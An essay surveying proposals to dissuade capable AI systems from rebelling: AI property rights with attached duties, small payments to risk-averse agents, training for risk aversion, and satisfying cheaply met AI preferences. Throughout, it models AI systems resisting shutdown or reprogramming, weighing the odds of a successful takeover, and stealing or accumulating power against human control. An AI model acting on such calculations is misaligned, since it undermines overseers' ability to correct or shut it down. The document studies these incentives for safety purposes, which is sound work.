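Salib and Goldstein consider future AI systems that are at least as capable as people and have their own goals. Under present law, such a system would be a company's property. If its goals overlapped with the company's by 40% and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company would want to switch it off or reprogram it. A system that expected this would have reason to resist, and people would have reason to act before it did. Threatening it with further punishment would do little to deter it because, like an assistant whose budget has nearly run out, it already expects to lose everything.

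The two scholars propose that AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue. They think a simple right not to be shut down would work less well, because people could not credibly promise to honour it and because it would benefit the AI only at people's expense. Trade can benefit both sides. For example, people might supply computing power in return for a cure for a cancer.

Suppose a war would destroy 20 of the 100 units in the world and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can then expect 40 units from fighting, so any split that gives both more than 40 is better for both. A war would also end trade, which adds new wealth every year. In Salib and Goldstein's model, the gains from trade turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Neither side would then gain by attacking a peaceful partner, but either might still attack for fear of being attacked, so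 the two sides would need trust as well as trade.

One objection is that property makes its owner stronger. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent trades only while it gains more from trade than from seizure, and wealth can reduce the resources that seizure takes. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI would have to be extremely powerful before it preferred seizure. It would need to win while losing almost nothing, and have no use for human work, even work that freed its own time for something better. They accept that rights could make matters worse if a moderately powerful system used its wealth to become that powerful. They therefore propose attaching duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons or improving its own abilities without oversight. Penalties would depend on how much power the AI gained from a violation, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone.

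Such duties do not fully remove the commitment problem, since people who expect an AI to become too powerful for the rules to constrain may want to attack while they still have the advantage. The case for rights rests on game theory and comparisons with companies and trading nations, not on tests of agents.

### Small payments for cautious agents

A stake need not be large if the agent dislikes risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, compares two AI systems that each have a 50% chance of taking over the universe. The one that is risk-neutral in resources will hold back only if offered more than half the universe. Nobody could provide or credibly promise that much, and handing it over would help the AI seize the rest.

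The other system gets less and less value from each extra dollar. Its utility from wealth *w* is

u(*w*) = 1 − exp(−0.01*w*),

which rises towards 1 but never passes it. Even the whole universe is worth no more than 1 to this system, so an even chance of winning it is worth 0.5. Suppose the AI is only 51% sure that people will pay what they promise. An offer of *x* dollars is then worth 0.51 × u(*x*), which exceeds 0.5 when *x* is about $394. If it is 90% sure of payment, about $81 is enough. Forethought works out that $394 is equivalent to a wage of roughly 10 cents a day.

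The payments are too small to buy much power, which answers the objection to large stakes. But they work only if the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. With this utility function, the AI's attitude to a given gamble does not change as it gets richer, so training agents to have such preferences would weaken the link between reserves and risk-taking.

This utility function would not remove the gambling that comes from capped losses. An agent with $1 and one round left would still gamble if offered a choice between a sure $1 and an even chance of winning or losing $10. Taking the sure $1 would leave it with $2, which has a utility of about 0.020. Gambling would leave it with either $11 or nothing, for an average utility of about 0.052. The agent is almost risk-neutral over such small sums.

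Making the agent much more risk-averse could replace rare, large attacks with frequent petty theft. In an example from Forethought, an agent can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal for a 99% chance of $10. An extremely cautious agent steals, because it cares more about getting something than about how much it gets.

Researchers have begun to test whether training can produce the right amount of risk aversion. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) trained four open models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave as if they were always given a written description of a risk-averse character. The two Gemma models came close to matching the behaviour that the description itself produced, but two Qwen models improved much less on the standard questions. When the researchers changed the question format, the best-trained Qwen versions chose correctly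 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the standard format. The largest Gemma model became too cautious on gambles where the options were almost equally good.

Training also shifted all four models' preferences toward immediate rewards. A short horizon is one of the conditions under which an agent with low reserves gambles, so training might reduce risk-taking in one way and encourage it in another. Dhoot and colleagues tested choices and simple tool use, with no rival to attack. Nobody can safely test whether the models would stay cautious if they had a real chance of taking over.

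### Can an agent have enough?

Some AI systems may want things that developers can easily provide. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests providing them as long as developers do not catch the system undermining human control. For instance, if a model wants a high score, developers can record one without using it to change the model that people rely on. A system that gets what it wants this way may have less reason to undermine human control, just as a person who can buy food has less reason to steal it.

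Developers would first look for a guaranteed reward that the AI values as much as a 99% chance of the outcome it most wants among those that are cheap to provide. If the AI is 90% confident that developers will keep providing the reward, it should rebel to get that outcome only if its chance of success exceeds about 89%. The guarantee gives the AI less reason to gamble on rebellion, just as a reliable food supply gives an animal less reason to take risks for food.

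*Can the AI be satisfied*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a single open-ended want is enough to keep an agent from ever being satisfied. A person's need for oxygen is easy to meet, but someone who also wants to improve the world will never have enough. The risk-averse AI could have the same problem. Suppose we add *w* divided by a million to its utility, where *w* is its wealth in dollars. An even chance of a billion dollars then adds 500 units of expected utility through this term alone, while everything else the AI wants is worth at most 1. The AI would be cautious with hundreds of dollars and reckless with billions, so tests with small prizes could easily miss the danger.

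Redwood Research accepts that satisfying an AI's easily satisfied preferences could leave it free to pursue its ambitious ones. If easily satisfied preferences accounted for 90% of an AI's unwanted motives and ambition for 10%, removing the former would leave mostly ambition. The AI might then move from small-scale cheating to a patient attempt to gain power.

Developers would also have to find out what an AI wants. In an informal trial of the method, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having its own preferences. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to the charity GiveDirectly, with $5 more for completing the task, and in the other it rejected both options. The experimenter made the donation anyway, because an AI has little reason to reveal its preferences if it expects the offer to be a trick.
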